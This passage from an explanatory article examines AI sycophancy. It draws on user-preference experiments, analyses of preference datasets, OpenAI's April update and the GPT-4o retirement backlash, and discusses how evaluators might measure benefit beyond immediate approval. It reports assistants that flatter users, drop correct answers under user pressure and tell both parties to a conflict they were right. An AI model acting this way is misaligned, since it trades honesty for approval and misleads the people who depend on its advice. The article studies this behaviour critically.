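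Ibrahim and colleagues also tested which style people would choose. Five hundred participants described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabeled assistants: a sycophantic one that affirmed their views, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, while about a third would have done so by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

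This choice is not necessarily a mistake, since people who wanted comfort may have picked the assistant that provided it. The sycophantic assistant affirmed people's views regardless of merit, so some of its support was probably appropriate. More than 45% of participants preferred one of the other two assistants.

To measure later effects, the same researchers assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to a group with no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, users of the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ in emotional well-being. The only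 evidence of harm is therefore the small difference in satisfaction, which the researchers had planned to treat as exploratory.

The three-week study also bears on OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction. People consistently found the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the neutral one, and their sense that it understood them grew. A developer who surveyed users after three weeks would still have favored it. But the users who complained about the April update turned against it within days, perhaps because its flattery was cruder or because they weren't asking for emotional support.

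### An accurate assistant with lower ratings

Sycophancy can also lead an assistant to abandon correct answers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an unmodified GPT-5.4-mini with three versions given different instructions. One of the three put accuracy first, and the other two were sycophantic to different degrees. On factual questions without pressure, all four scored 53–54%. The researchers then tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

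In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to adopt a four-day workweek, with one of the versions. Another 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them using feedback from one of the versions. The table gives the ratings from the policy discussions as differences from the accuracy-first version on a five-point scale. A model judge graded the emails from 0 to 5.

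| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction | Improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

The instructions that made the model most accurate on the factual test also made it less pleasant on the policy questions, where participants gave it the lowest ratings. The policy questions had no correct answer and participants never saw the factual test, so they did not knowingly prefer wrong answers.

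Naveed and Fain could not tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. Cheng and colleagues had varied these separately, giving some people replies in a warm, informal style and others the same content in a neutral style. Agreement raised the quality ratings, while style had no significant effect on them. This suggests that politer wording alone would not have closed the gap, though the people in that experiment read a single reply instead of having a debate.

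Users showed no sign of wanting more flattery than they already got. The default version scored as well as the two sycophantic ones on respect, satisfaction and trust. It was already quite agreeable and validated the user in 78% of replies to a set of personal and social prompts, compared with 50% for the accuracy-first version. Making the default more sycophantic would therefore not have raised its approval. But a developer who relied on approval could also have missed the difference in accuracy, since the version that ended up with 8.7% of its answers correct was about as popular as the one with 59.6%.

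The accuracy-first version also had no measurable benefit in the writing task, where its users added more words but their final emails were no better. The confidence intervals rule out differences of more than about 0.2 points between the default and any other version. The emails were short complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbor, so blunt criticism may have had little room to improve them. On this evidence, a lower rating does not indicate that an assistant is helping people.

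### How much preference data favors agreement

If people liked agreement in general, the datasets developers use to train reward models should show it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked three of these datasets. A model scored how far each reply agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. It also judged whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a valid claim is not sycophancy. The model's labels matched the majority of human labels on about 92% of a test sample.

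Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful reply. The other two datasets are *Community Alignment*, which Meta collected in five countries, and votes from Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues worked at Meta.

| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
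| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for agreement as weak. The gaps look small partly because the two replies in many pairs agreed with the user equally. When the replies differed, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Training could turn a 59% preference into a habit, as with the metaphor of time as a river.

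Much of the preference was for warranted agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was 14.2 points when users made valid factual claims, but 23.4 points when they made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as wrongly blaming someone else for a quarrel. The 23.4-point figure could come from little more than 100 comparisons, which would mean a margin of error of about 13 points. The corresponding gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The raters' instructions may explain part of this variation, since Arena's visitors were choosing replies for themselves, while Community Alignment was a study of people's values.

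These results make it less likely that human preferences are the whole explanation for sycophancy, but they don't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause in the April update. Clicking a button under a single reply differs from comparing two replies, and nobody outside OpenAI has the ChatGPT data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found other possible causes. Training a small model on a model judge's scores made it about 3 percentage points more likely to agree inappropriately when the judge's rubric emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness than when the rubric played them down. Placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. OpenAI likewise said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

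### When users asked for GPT-4o back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users objected, some because the change had disrupted their work and others because they had lost what felt like a companion. By the next day, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 it was available again to all paying users, as the software developer Willison (2025) recorded on his blog.

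*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counted 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 on a Reddit forum in the week after its release. At least 30.5% involved emotional engagement, such as companionship or therapy, compared with about 1.8% of all ChatGPT use. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found that 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described depending on it for work.

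Some of the anger had causes other than the model's personality. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the same campaign by subject. Around 15% described people's experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Someone could object to losing a familiar tool without notice even if the new one was just as good.

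In a comparison by Surge AI, which sells human ratings to AI developers, evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. Tastes seem to have been almost evenly divided, so choosing the winner for everyone would disappoint almost as many people as it pleased. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in response to the complaints, some developers on its forum objected. In the thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, one complained that replies had started to include "Great question!" and said that the model's clinical manner had been valuable for their work.

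OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion in April, when it wrote that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. It later let people choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, it cited these options and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates how many wanted to use GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, who had to select it themselves.

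Letting people choose a style works well for warmth, formality or length, because different styles suit different people. It works less well for sycophancy. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, most people who had tried the alternatives still chose the assistant that agreed with them. Warmth and agreement may also be hard to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

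### Immediate liking, later reflection and outcomes

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding after an argument. An evaluator could ask them to rate the reply immediately, ask again a month later, or find out whether the two are still friends. A different reply could score best on each measure.

An immediate rating is easy to collect, and it is the right measure for some questions, such as whether the user found a reply cold or hard to follow. But the user can't tell from one conversation whether the assistant would have supported the friend too. Naveed and Fain tested this with pairs of prompts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. The default version of their model told both people that they were not in the wrong in 24.6% of the pairs, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 62.7%.

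Asking users again later gives them time to learn more, but the steady ratings in the three-week study suggest that time alone may not be enough. Cheng and colleagues think preferences may change once people can see the sycophancy. An evaluator could test this by showing users the reply the same assistant gave to the friend's version of events, then asking them to re-rate the reply they received. Users who still preferred the supportive reply would be making a better-informed choice.

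Measuring outcomes comes closest to measuring benefit, but it is slow and expensive. A study needs roughly 390 people per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in social satisfaction, about 0.2 standard deviations. The evaluator must also decide which outcome matters. The wedding guest might be happier without the friend, and the three-week study found lower social satisfaction but no difference in well-being.

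Commercial measures can look like outcomes without showing that users benefit. People return to an assistant that flatters them as well as to one that solves their problems. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment", and that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The April update had done well on daily returns. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

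An evaluator can combine these measures by letting preference decide between replies that pass a separate check. OpenAI's launch rules work roughly this way, since a model that users like can still fail for sycophancy. The check is straightforward when the user makes a false claim that the evaluator can look up. It is harder for the argument about the wedding, where the chatbot has heard only one side and the evaluator must decide how much the chatbot should question the user's account.
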